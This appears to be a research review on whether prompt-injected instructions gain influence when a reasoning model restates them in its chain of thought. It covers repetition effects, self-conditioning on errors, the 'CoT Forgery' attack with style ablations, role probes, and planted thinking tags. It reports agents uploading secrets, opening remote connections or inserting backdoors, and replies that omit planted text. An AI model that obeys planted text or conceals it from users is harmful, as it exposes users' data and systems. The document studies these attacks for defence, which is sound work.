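# Untrusted Quoted Text in a Reasoning Model's Chain of Thought

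## How untrusted text gets into a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. When developers connect such a model to tools, such as a browser, a mail account or a file system, it becomes an agent that can open a web page, work out what to do about it, and act. Much of what an agent reads comes from people with no right to instruct it, and security researchers call such text untrusted content. Agents often restate parts of this content in their traces, either word for word or in paraphrase. The question is whether an instruction planted in untrusted content gains influence over the agent's later steps once the agent has restated it, and if so, why.

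### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the process repeats. Anything that affects a later step must be in that sequence.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model reads as one continuous stream, in which the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning follow one another. Developers divide the stream with special tags that assign each part a role: system, user, tool (for whatever a program returns), reasoning, or answer. Each role carries a level of authority. According to the paper, the reasoning tag marks text that the model should trust and act on, while the tool tag marks outside material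 that it should consider but never obey.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent goes through this stream in steps. At each step, the agent receives its context, which consists of the system prompt, the user's request, and its earlier tool calls with their outputs. It writes a block of reasoning, then either calls a tool or replies. If it calls a tool, the software runs the call and appends the output to the stream under the tool tag, and the next step begins.

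How long a restatement stays in the model's context depends on the format. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these two reasoning models with downloadable weights can interleave tool calls with their reasoning, and developers should remove the reasoning traces of past turns from longer conversations. Under this format, a restatement can affect every remaining step of the current turn and is removed when the user's next message starts a new one.

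Suppose an agent can open files and send mail, and a user asks it to summarize a supplier's report. Near the end of the report, somebody has planted a request to forward the customer list to an outside address. When the agent opens the report, the request enters the stream under the tool tag, and every reasoning token that follows depends on it to some degree. If the trace repeats the request, the request appears in the stream a second time, now under the reasoning tag.

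### Planted instructions and how researchers count them

The planted request is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that a third party hides in untrusted content so that the model will follow it. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with first describing the attack, and says it was new because the attacker never talks to the model and only has to poison something the model will read. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that this can do more harm than an attack by the user because an innocent user can set it off just by asking for a page, the agent often holds powerful tools, and one attacker can plant instructions in many pages at once. The effects can also reach outside the computer. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which an emailed invitation could let an attacker locate the recipient and turn on a boiler.

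The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instructions. Ye and colleagues ran a test similar to the supplier's report example. An agent with a file of secrets on its machine had to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to send the file out. An attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Across 100 attacks, this plain version worked at most 2% of the time on every model they tried except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time.

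Such percentages depend on what counts as obeying. Jia and colleagues used AgentDojo, a test environment where agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks. On the banking tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, had an attack success rate of 48% if any harmful tool call containing the attacker's details counted, and 34% if the attacker's goal had to be met in full. For example, a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line counts only under the looser standard. Results also vary by chance, and benchmarks usually try each pairing of task and injection only once. When Jia and colleagues ran the same task twice with reasoning switched on, the two outcomes agreed in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the setting.

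### The authority of quoted text

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks sources of instruction. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and then overridable guidelines. Tool messages, quoted text, file attachments and the assistant's own messages rank below all of these and have no authority. A model should treat any instruction it finds in quoted text or tool output, including a planted request, as information.

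As an exception to this rule, users and developers can give a document authority, sometimes without saying so. A programmer who asks an agent to add a feature, for example, expects it to follow the project's README file. The model must therefore judge how much to trust a document, and OpenAI tells it to consider where the text came from: an instruction file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. If the model restates the text without its source, it omits the main information it was supposed to consider.

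OpenAI's ranking does not list the reasoning trace separately. The *Model Spec* defines hidden chain of thought as a message the model generates. Model-generated messages belong to the assistant, so the trace seems to have no authority to instruct either. Yet the same definition describes the trace as guiding the model's behavior, which is its purpose. The application also assigns a role to each message as a whole, so when the agent copies a sentence from the report into its reasoning, nothing in this scheme preserves the sentence's original label.

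OpenAI's other published rankings treat such a copy differently. The gpt-oss model card uses the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Because this order puts the model's own text above tool output, a sentence copied from the report into the trace moves up one rank. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training dataset from OpenAI, uses the order system, developer, user, tool, which omits the assistant's own text.

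Guo and colleagues also state their rule formally. It starts with the set of all possible responses and goes down the ranking, keeping only those that satisfy each role's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores that role's conflicting instructions. For the supplier's report, applying the user's request leaves every response that contains a summary. Applying the planted request then leaves only those that also forward the customer list. Such responses exist because forwarding a file does not contradict summarising a report. Read literally, and with no higher rule against sending files out, the procedure would therefore let the planted request through. The further premise that tool output is untrusted blocks it. Guo and colleagues state this premise, and the *Model Spec* applies it by giving tool output no authority by default.

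All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which usually aims up to three months ahead of current behavior.

### Four forms a restatement can take

After the agent opens the supplier's report and begins to reason, the request to forward the customer list can appear in the trace in several ways, or not at all.

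| Form | What the trace might contain | What it keeps of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted with attribution | The report contains the words "forward the customer list". | The source is explicit |
| Paraphrased without attribution | The customer list also needs to go to the outside address. | Nothing; it could be a note or an intention |
| Adopted as a plan step | Summarise the report, then send the customer list. | Nothing; the request is now part of the task |
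| Not mentioned | The report covers prices and deliveries. | The request stands only in the tool output |

The first and third rows differ in what philosophers of language call use and mention. A writer uses a sentence to do something such as assert, order or plan, and mentions it when talking about the sentence itself. "Send the list" in a plan is a use, and "the report contains the words 'send the list'" is a mention. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) classes quotation as a form of metalanguage, or language about language, because it refers to another text or act of speech. In ordinary prose, quotation marks and a named speaker distinguish mention from use. Reasoning traces tend to read like hurried notes, where both of these markers are easily lost, and the paraphrase in the second row could be read as either use or mention.

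A model should often mention a planted request. In one worked example in the *Model Spec*, a user pastes in an article about productivity with a postscript containing a request to search the user's mail and forward whatever turns up. In the approved response, the model drafts the summary, points out the postscript, and asks whether the user really meant it. Restating the request and attributing it to the article protects the user. Similarly, when Jia and colleagues score an agent's compliance, they do not count text that it copies verbatim from the injection.

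Real traces are less tidy than the table. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reproduces several from its experiments. DeepSeek's R1 reasoned that a planted button was a "content-reveal mechanism", which made clicking it a natural step in the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, sent to collect negative reviews, wrote that the page seemed to carry a policy announcement blocking the full content. It correctly identified where the text was and still complied, so a model can name the source of a text without doubting it. GPT-5 clicked with no reasoning on record, possibly because the planted text had asked for brief narration. But OpenAI shows outsiders at most a summary of its models' hidden reasoning, so GPT-5 may have restated the planted text without the record showing it. These are hand-picked cases and don't show how common each form is.

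### The restatement effect

The question about influence can now take the form of a quantity:

*restatement effect* = P(obey | input, trace with the restatement) − P(obey | input, matched trace without it)

The input is everything before the reasoning starts, including the planted request, and it must be identical with and without the restatement. In a hypothetical example, if the agent forwards the customer list in 30 of 100 continuations when its trace contains the restatement, and in 18 of 100 when it does not, the effect is 12 percentage points. The effect can be negative, and each form of restatement has its own effect.

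To measure how restating the request in the trace affects whether the agent obeys it, the experimenter has to fix the input, add or remove the restatement, and let the model continue many times from each version. Sorting ordinary runs by whether the request appears in the trace would not be enough, because the restatement may result from the agent's decision without influencing it. An agent already on its way to obeying is more likely to write the request down as a plan step, and an agent about to refuse is more likely to quote it with a warning. Removing the restatement also shortens the reasoning, so a fairer comparison replaces it with a restatement of a harmless sentence from the same report, of about the same length and in the same place.

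Jia and colleagues developed much of the method needed to study the restatement effect, though they used it to find out when an agent decides to obey an injection. They replay an episode up to the step at which the agent reads the injection, check that the rebuilt prompt matches the original byte for byte, and then sample the rest of the episode repeatedly. They also cut a trace partway through and sample four continuations from the cut. Studying the effect would also require editing the trace.

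If the effect turns out to be positive, it could have three causes. One is repetition, because the request now occurs twice and the second copy is closer to the point where the agent acts. Another is apparent authorship, because the copy appears under the reasoning tag in the model's own style. The third is lost attribution, because the words that tied the request to the report are gone and later steps contain nothing to show who made the request.

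An unattributed paraphrase in the trace repeats the planted request, puts it under the reasoning tag, and drops its source, so experiments have to separate these changes. Printing the planted sentence twice in the report adds repetition without changing authorship or source. Quoting it in the trace and naming the report adds a copy under the reasoning tag but keeps the source. Deleting the report's name from that quotation removes the attribution, but also makes the request read more like the model's own idea. Writing in the trace that "somebody" wants the customer list forwarded would help separate these two effects, because it omits the source while making clear that the request is someone else's.

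Researchers hold three views about how restating untrusted text in its reasoning affects a model. The first is that repetition adds weight, because text already in the stream makes similar text, and actions consistent with it, more likely. The second, which Ye and colleagues defend under the name of role confusion, is that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds and not by its tag, so they trust a request restated in the style of reasoning as they would their own thoughts. The third is that reasoning helps a model resist, because a model that spells out a planted command can check it against its instructions and reject it, which would make the restatement effect negative. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* traces this expectation to work on self-correction.

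## The case that repeating a text gives it more weight

According to the first view, repeating a planted request gives it more weight, no matter who wrote the copy or which tag it appears under.

Part of the argument is that copying a text puts it closer to the model's next decision. In the supplier's report, the planted request may be thousands of tokens before the point where the agent chooses its next tool call, while a copy in the trace may be only a few dozen tokens before it. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that the most recent tokens influence the next one most strongly. An attacker who controls only a file normally cannot write at the end of the stream, because the model is writing there, but the attacker's words end up there if the model copies them into its reasoning.

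A copy also benefits from attention, the operation that lets each token draw on information from other tokens. In most language models, a token can't draw on those after it, so the model processes the first word of a sentence without any information about the last. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) point out in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that a second copy removes this limit, since every token in it can draw on the whole of the first. A restatement in the trace can also draw on the rest of the report, the list of tools, and any reasoning in between.

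Finally, models continue patterns because their basic training rewards them for predicting the most likely next token, and in ordinary text, whatever has occurred once tends to occur again. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested an older family of code models on 100,000 unfinished Python functions. The models made a given type of error 7 to 200 times as often when the code already contained an error of that type. Some of this gap may come from the files themselves, because a careless programmer's project could lead the models to make more mistakes of every kind. Similarly, once a trace mentions forwarding the customer list, the model becomes more likely to write about forwarding it again, and perhaps to forward it.

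This case depends on models copying text into their reasoning, and they often do. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, trained a small classifier to detect restatements of the user's question at the start of a trace. It found them in 71% to 86% of the traces that three open reasoning models wrote for a set of school mathematics problems.

### Attacks that depend on copying

Li and colleagues turned the argument about position into an attack. Their setting is a programmer who asks a reasoning model to examine code from a public repository. Models doing this kind of work often repeat the names of functions and variables in their traces, so an attacker can replace a function name with a string of tokens, the trigger, and wait for the model to copy it. The attacker looks for a trigger that maximises

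*P(target | instruction, code with trigger, reasoning prefix, copied trigger)*

The reasoning prefix is what the model writes before it copies the name, and the target is the text the attacker wants the model to write next. The trigger appears twice in the condition, first in the code and then in the trace, immediately before the target.

Li and colleagues searched for triggers that would make a model repeat itself until it reached its length limit, end its output too early, refuse a harmless request, stop reasoning too early, or call safe code vulnerable. Their method used the model's gradients to find promising token swaps, which requires full access to the model's weights. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the code was a 35-line smart contract.

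In the easiest setting, the instruction, the code and the reasoning prefix all stayed fixed, and the search could change only the string in the trace. It produced all five effects. This shows that a short string in the right place can redirect a trace, but the string did not have to match the one in the code, so it was not a true copy. In the next setting, the same string had to appear in both the code and the trace. The search still produced three effects. The two that required the model to end its output or its reasoning early failed every time, and a single case took about six hours.

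In practice, an attacker would not know the user's exact instruction or the words the model will write before it copies the function name. The researchers estimated that finding a trigger that works for one instruction and 25 different reasoning prefixes would take 80 days. Covering 25 instructions as well would take more than 8,000 days, or about 22 years, so they ran neither search. They did find that a highly repetitive function name, which required no search, sent an 8-billion-parameter model into an endless loop whether the user had asked it to find vulnerabilities, summarise the code or repair it.

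These triggers are mostly strings of unrelated word fragments, chosen for their effect on the next token. They contain no recognisable instruction, whereas any effect of the request in the supplier's report would come from its meaning. The experiments also do not include a comparison where the trigger appears in the code but the model does not copy it. They support the claim that text at the end of the stream strongly affects what the model writes next, but they do not show how much more effect an ordinary sentence has when it is repeated there.

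### Repeating a harmless prompt

Leviathan and colleagues tested repetition by sending the user's whole prompt twice. They ran seven commercial models on ten benchmark versions, for a total of 70 combinations, and asked the models to answer without reasoning. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 combinations and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content.

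The largest gains came on tasks where the prompt states what to look for only after the material to be searched. In one, the model received a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt once raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. On multiple-choice tests, the gain was larger when the options came before the question. This fits the explanation from attention, because the model can process the second copy of the options with the question already in context.

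When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, most of the benefit of repeating the prompt disappeared. Repetition significantly improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1, and made no significant difference in 22. At their significance threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 28 tests. They had expected this, because reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt. If they are right, a restatement in the reasoning trace has the same effect as a second copy in the input.

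In an earlier study, *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models reading-comprehension questions and repeated each question one, three or five times. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points in some cases and fell in others, but no difference was statistically significant. The two results are partly compatible, because Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, usually after the passage, where the model could already process it in light of the preceding text. However, accuracy also hardly changed in a variant that placed the question both before and after the passage, which let the model process the passage with the question in view. Attention to a second copy seems to help when the order of the text kept the model from using important information the first time, and to do little otherwise. A plain request to forward a file makes sense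 on first reading, so repeating it probably adds little in this way.

Only Hao and colleagues edited the trace itself. They inserted a restatement of the question into traces that had ended in wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in two reasoning models and did not change in a base model without reasoning training. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the rest of its trace with and without the opening restatement. Each later token was on average about three times as likely with the restatement, and the increase was slightly larger in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that a restatement can act like confirmation bias, making flawed but coherent reasoning seem more plausible. But the model wrote these continuations after the restatement, so they should be more likely with it than without it.

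In all of these experiments, the user wanted the model to attend to the restated text. Models use the second copy, since it improves their answers, and the mechanism is not specific to legitimate text.

### Self-conditioning

The closest evidence on harmful text comes from models' own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to a running total and report the result. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right.

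Accuracy nevertheless fell as the turns went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total received full credit. An earlier wrong total therefore could not make the next answer count as wrong through arithmetic alone.

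Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that the length of the context reduces accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of injected errors rose, although the length stayed the same. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. In their explanation, a model trained to continue its context will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, through the same ability that lets it learn a task from a few good examples.

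Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong.

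They offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may have led these models to focus on getting the task right rather than on continuing the text. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began afresh. The traces did not refer back to earlier answers, and non-thinking models improved when they could see only the most recent turns. Both findings fit the second reason. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps, with their earlier steps left in the context, did not stop them from conditioning on their errors.

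Which reason is right matters for the agent with the supplier's report. If reinforcement learning provides the protection, that protection might extend to a restated request. If the protection comes from deleting old traces, it does not help within a turn, because the restatement is still in the trace the model is continuing.

Reasoning models can get caught in their own repetitions inside a single trace. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if a run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. On competition mathematics, when the software always chose the most likely next token, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped, compared with 37% from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. As a loop went on, the model became steadily more confident in continuing it. In a small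 model they trained on paths through a graph, one looping example in a thousand was enough to produce this rise in confidence.

The same experiments suggest that repetition alone doesn't show that a text has gained weight. In a version of the graph task, the model kept returning to a junction and choosing the same branch. But the branch it ranked second also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. The model had never taken that second branch, so earlier choices of it cannot explain its stable ranking. Pipis and colleagues conclude that much of the repetition came from a persistent error in what the model had learned. Likewise, an agent that mentions the customer list five times may have been inclined to forward it from the start.

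### When the model knows the text is wrong

The Qwen3 result, which suggests that thinking removes the problem, comes from a task in which a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the numbers again. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on text that is harder to ignore. They gave each model a problem with one or two incorrect solutions, told it to check each solution, and asked for a new one. On mathematics, most of the open models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points compared with solving the problem from scratch. One incorrect solution cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on a set of hard competition problems from 52% to 18%. The same model was also by far the most vulnerable to Ye and colleagues' plain attack. GPT-5 lost less than one point on those competition problems and about six on another set.

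The drafts also shaped how the models approached the problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and every solution can be drawn as a tree. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In traces where a model correctly rejected the draft on its own, the Nemotron models recovered much or all of their accuracy, but gpt-oss-20b remained far below its normal level.

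The drafts came from a pool of open models and appeared in the prompt, so Cheng and colleagues show that a text can influence a model's later reasoning without being mistaken for the model's own thoughts. They also show that a model can reject a text and still be influenced by it. An agent that writes "this request looks suspicious" may still give the request some weight.

### Earlier answers and later ones

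None of these experiments varies how often the same wrong text appears. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) does, using invented conversations in which the assistant has already given the same wrong answer one, two, three or five times. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the performance of three small open models fell almost steadily as the repetitions increased, by between 10% and 42% after one wrong answer and between 24% and 62% after five. The researchers picked the wrong answers at random, so the models were not especially prone to those mistakes. Even so, when the models went wrong, they mostly chose the option they had just seen. For one 2-billion-parameter model, the inserted answer made up 45% of errors after two repetitions and 94% after five.

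Three larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also lost accuracy after mistakes attributed to the assistant, on average 37% on spatial mathematics problems and 36% on coding. On controversial questions, they abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user stated it. Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that models defer more to text presented as their own, which would be a second cause alongside repetition.

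The direction of influence is less dependable than these results suggest. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of related yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the change in the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite, so they are zero at 50% and negative below it.

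Changing that one word shifted the probability of the second answer by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in all but one model. But a "Yes" often made the next "Yes" less likely. The first answer made the same second answer more likely in 12% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. In one model, that share rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told it to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. Staying consistent is therefore only one way a model can use what it has already said. Because the questions in each pair differed and thinking was off, this is weaker evidence about exact repetition than about earlier statements in general.

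### A worked illustration

Log-odds can also express the first view in numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's log-odds of obeying the planted request start at −3 and that each restatement adds 0.8, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The right-hand column applies the same shift to a more resistant agent that starts at −6.

| Restatements | Chance of obeying, starting at −3 | Chance of obeying, starting at −6 |
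|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 35% | 2.7% |

The first agent goes from rarely obeying to obeying about one time in three, while the second still almost never obeys. If repetition works like this, the restatement effect in percentage points depends heavily on how often the agent obeys without the restatement, and a test on a well-defended model could miss it.

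No one has measured the figure of 0.8, and using the same step for every repetition may overstate the effect, because later repetitions appear to add less than the first. In Nam and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, one wrong answer reduced the most affected model's performance by 42%, and four more brought the loss to at most 62%.

### From errors to planted instructions

Wrong sums, flawed drafts and doubled questions differ from adversarial instructions in two important ways. First, a wrong draft is a candidate answer to the user's question, so it makes sense for a model to read it closely and reuse parts of it, whereas the request to forward the customer list has nothing to do with the summary the user wants. Second, developers train models to disregard such requests, and training can change how much weight a text receives. When Nam and colleagues inserted mistakes into the examples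 used for reinforcement learning, accuracy in the presence of such mistakes was 43% to 60% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Repeating a request is also different from carrying it out. In the invented conversations, the assistant had repeatedly chosen option B, so continuing the pattern meant choosing B again. In a trace, the agent often only mentions the request. After noting three times that the report contains a strange request, the agent may be most likely to note it again or warn the user. Pattern continuation favours obedience most clearly when the agent has already written the request down as a step in its plan. It could just as well strengthen a refusal that the agent has begun to write.

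Repetition also gives the user's request more weight. If traces usually open by restating the task, the agent has often repeated "summarise the report" before it reaches the planted sentence. The effect should depend on the balance between the two, and an agent that keeps returning to the user's request might better resist the planted sentence.

The results from Cheng and colleagues are the most applicable here because they come from reasoning models and persist even when the text is labelled as wrong. This resembles the case where an agent has correctly attributed a request and rejected it. The results make it plausible that a restated request still has some influence on what follows, with the largest effects in smaller models. Cheng and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit this to strengthen prompt injections, though they did not test it.

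If only repetition and position matter, a second copy of the planted sentence should raise obedience by the same amount whether it is in the tool output or the trace, as long as its distance from the agent's next action is the same. Naming the source should also make little difference.

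## The case that models trust whatever sounds like their own thinking

The second view predicts that location matters. If a model gives its own reasoning more authority than tool output, a copy of the planted request in the trace should raise obedience more than a second copy in the supplier's report. Ye and colleagues describe role confusion, in which a model gives text that sounds like a trusted role that role's authority, whatever tag surrounds it. In that case, the request may not need to reach the trace to gain the authority of the model's own reasoning.

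Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist a planted command. It could recognise that the command arrived as tool output and treat it as data, which would work however the attacker phrased it. Or it could recognise an attack familiar from its training, such as a request to upload a file of secrets, but this would fail against an unfamiliar one. They think current models rely mostly on the second method. Their evidence comes from an attack that a model should reject at once if it knows the text came from outside.

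### Forged reasoning

The CoT Forgery attack attaches fake reasoning to a forbidden request. A second language model writes a paragraph that imitates the target model's reasoning trace and concludes that the request is permissible. The attacker puts the request and the paragraph in a user message or a web page and gets only one try.

Ye and colleagues first tested this on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests when they came alone or in standard jailbreaks. When forged reasoning was added, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three versions of GPT-5 complied 17% to 52%. The same attack worked 74% to 92% of the time on models from three other developers.

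In Ye and colleagues' agent test with the file of secrets, adding forged reasoning to the page raised the attack's success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model, including those on which the plain command had almost always failed. In one run they show, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it should not upload secrets, then followed the forged paragraph and uploaded them.

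Ye and colleagues tested whether the models were simply persuaded by the argument in a forged paragraph. They replaced plausible arguments with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions worked 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. When they kept the argument but rewrote it in ordinary prose, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

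On gpt-oss-20b, they also removed one feature of the style at a time. Rewriting a trace's fragmentary sentences as normal ones had the largest effect.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 58% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 42% |
| Write in full, normal sentences | 26% |
| Remove all features of the style | 10% |

These experiments make it unlikely that the quality of the argument explains the attack's success, but they don't rule out a narrower explanation than role confusion. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models and o4-mini to recall and apply safety policies in their traces, and the forged paragraphs supply an invented policy in that form. This training may account for some of the very high success rates on those three models, though the attack also worked on models from other developers.

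### Role probes

Ye and colleagues built role probes to test whether models internally represent forged text as their own reasoning. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token. Training one on real conversations would not have worked, because reasoning in those conversations has both the reasoning tag and the style of reasoning, and the classifier could learn to recognise either.

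They therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of the five roles in turn. The words were identical in all five versions, and filler text evened out their positions, so the probe could separate the roles only by what the tags did to the activations. At each layer of the model, the probe gives every token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for reasoning the token's CoTness:

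*CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)*

Here *h_t* denotes the activations at token *t*. A CoTness of 85% means that, based on the token's activations, the probe assigns an 85% probability that the token is under the reasoning tag. Userness and Toolness work the same way.

Although the probes had learned only from tags, they responded to style. In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% under the correct tags. The average was 83% when the researchers deleted all the tags, and 85% when they put the entire conversation under the user tag. In a wider test on four open models, they put real user messages under the tool tag. Average Userness remained between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

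Forged reasoning in user messages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The score started low and climbed through the forged passage. Forged reasoning rewritten in ordinary prose scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

That last result partly repeats the style experiment, because the 626 attempts combine the original forgeries with their rewritten versions. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ye and colleagues embedded one fixed command in web pages using 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role that each framing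 claimed.

A high CoTness score from a linear probe shows that a text pushes the activations in the same direction as the reasoning tag does, but information about the real tag could persist in other directions. Ye and colleagues also varied only the text and did not edit the activations, so the score could be a by-product of whatever makes the attack succeed. Their probes cover four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

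An outside test gives this view qualified support. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to a Qwen and a Gemma model and measured how strongly planted text resembled system messages. They report the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score tracked success, at 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. But a simpler measure, how far the model's attention moved away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, and attention is also central to the first view. Gupta and Tembey warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack could partly explain all of these scores.

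### Whether tags still matter

Ye and colleagues conclude that a text's style overrides its tags. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that thinking tags, the markers that surround a model's reasoning, had a large effect on some of them.

In their agent experiment, the user asked for a summary of a business document in which the researchers had planted text. The text was meant to make the agent either open a remote connection to its own machine or insert a backdoor into a code repository. It took one of three forms: an ordinary request, reasoning that the target model had produced while doing the task, or reasoning from another model. The researchers tested each form with and without thinking tags around it, and ran every combination 50 times. The first figure in each cell below is for the remote connection and the second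 is for the backdoor.

| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own reasoning | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Other model's reasoning | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Ordinary request | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The ordinary request never succeeded, so the models did respond to the voice of the text. But on MiniMax-M2.5, text in the model's own voice was only about a fifth as effective without tags as with them. In a separate experiment, Illendula and colleagues planted short thoughts in user messages to try to make three models leak customer records. Tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

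These results do not directly contradict those of Ye and colleagues, because the two groups studied different kinds of tags. Ye and colleagues varied the real role tags, which the software places around a message. Illendula and colleagues varied tags that an attacker types inside a document, which always reached the agent as tool output. Typed tags imitate a role, much like a claim that the text comes from the user. The finding therefore fits the broader theory that models judge the source of a text by cues an attacker can fake, but it counts against the narrower claim that sounding like reasoning is enough. For MiniMax-M2.5, style had a small effect alone and a large one when combined with the markers.

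The advantage of text in a model's own style is also less certain than the table suggests. The passages came from traces in which the target model had worked out how to do the task, so they contained both its style and a plan that suited it. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two.

They also recorded whether the agent's final reply mentioned the planted text. The agent nearly always mentioned an ordinary request, but it left out planted reasoning in most runs, including many in which the attack failed. A user who read only the reply would therefore usually have had no warning of planted reasoning. When they planted MiniMax's reasoning in a document for GLM-5.2, with the remote connection as the goal, the agent failed to mention it in 92% of runs with tags and 22% without.

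Real tags also affect the activations of many models when the style of a text gives no clue to its source. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of 25 open models when the same neutral description appeared in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13, including both gpt-oss models, could also identify the assistant message as their own when asked who wrote it.

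Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six of these models, replacing a few components with those from the user version of the message. The models almost entirely stopped claiming the message as theirs but could still report the last number in it. The role probes do not provide this kind of causal evidence.

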